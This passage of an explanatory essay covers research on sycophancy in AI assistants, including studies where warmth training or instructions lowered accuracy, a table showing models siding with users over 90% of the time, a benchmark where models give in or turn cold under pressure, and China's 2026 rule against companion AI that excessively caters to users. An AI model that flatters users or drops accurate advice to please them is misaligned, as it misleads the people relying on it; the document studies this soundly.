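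The wording of the instruction matters too. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that an instruction to be warm at all times cut GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the highest trivia score of all the instructions they tested. On a small Llama model, however, the instruction to be warm at all times raised the score on school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because its detail helped the model reason. Developers therefore need to run a style-swap test on each setting and each model.

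Many people never open a menu for choosing an assistant's tone, and those who most want the assistant to agree with them could choose whichever tone sounds most supportive. The menu should change only the tone, and the assistant should give the same advice under every option.

### Less mirroring without coldness

Limiting mirroring could make an assistant harder to understand or colder. In the experiments with Konrad and with McMahon's debating chatbot, people found the versions that copied their language easier to deal with. A developer should therefore let the assistant use users' own names for things and limit mirroring only where it adds nothing to the advice. Coldness is easier to avoid, because an assistant can be kind without copying anyone. People were more satisfied with the friendly version of the embassy chatbot, which treated everyone the same.

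But training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In the final version of their study, Ibrahim and colleagues report that warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief. Shorter replies explained little of the increase, and models trained on cold replies again did not lose accuracy in the same way.

Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is the main cause. They trained three models on the unaltered replies from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and accuracy often fell as much as it did after training on warm versions. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, one model dropped from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the unaltered replies or the warm ones. They attribute the drops to the mismatch between those conversations and the test questions.

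Both results may be right. The original replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, so imitating them could make a newer model worse, and rewriting them to sound warmer may have improved them in other ways. Ibrahim's comparison of warm and cold rewrites avoids that problem, but cold replies are also more concise and direct, so warmth may not be the only difference that matters.

Shi and colleagues also made two versions of a smaller training set from material closer to the tests. In one, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the task, with direct answers to mathematics questions, firm ones to mistaken opinions and warm ones to people in distress.

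| Measure and model | Before training | Every reply warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure, Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Honesty under pressure, Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Honesty under pressure, DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |
| Resisting the user's opinion, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Resisting the user's opinion, Qwen3 8B | 6.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
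| Resisting the user's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Matching the tone to the task was better for honesty than constant warmth, though two of the three models still ended up less honest than they began. It did little to reduce sycophancy, since all three continued to side with the user more than 90% of the time. An instruction to reply firmly may also have changed the content of the replies, so tone may not explain all of the difference.

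The opposite mistake is to treat every sympathetic remark as sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues call the result the "paternalism trap". Their benchmark simulates users who keep pressing for the answer they want, and it gives models separate scores for holding to the evidence and for acknowledging what the user has told them. Under pressure, the eight models they tested tended to give in, or to become cold when told to put accuracy first. Such failures are probably less common in ordinary use, because the researchers preferred scenarios that another model had failed.

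A good reply to the user with the deadline would pass both tests: "That sounds like a hard week. I wouldn't say the file got corrupted, because he may ask for it. You could ask him tonight which tasks can wait."

### China's rule against excessive catering

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, address the problem directly. According to the English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), providers must not "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction", undermine users' real-world relationships, or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, places these bans in Article 8.

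According to a Japanese translation of the Measures by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), Article 2 limits the rule to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction. Companion apps are the obvious target. Just Security notes that the rule exempts ordinary customer service and question-answering tools, so it may not cover a general assistant that flatters someone about their work plan.

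The ban on catering also doesn't mention copied words or moods. A companion that picks up its user's slang would probably be allowed, but one that praised every plan in order to keep the user talking might not be. Much depends on how regulators interpret "excessively". If they judged it by style alone, companies could comply by removing the mimicry while keeping the flattery. A test of whether a companion changes its advice to please the user would be harder to evade.

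American states have taken a narrower approach. Xin (2026) compares a draft of the Chinese rule on artificial intimacy with laws in New York and California. In Xin's account, the American laws leave the relationship largely up to the user and restrict it only to prevent extreme harm such as suicide or self-harm.
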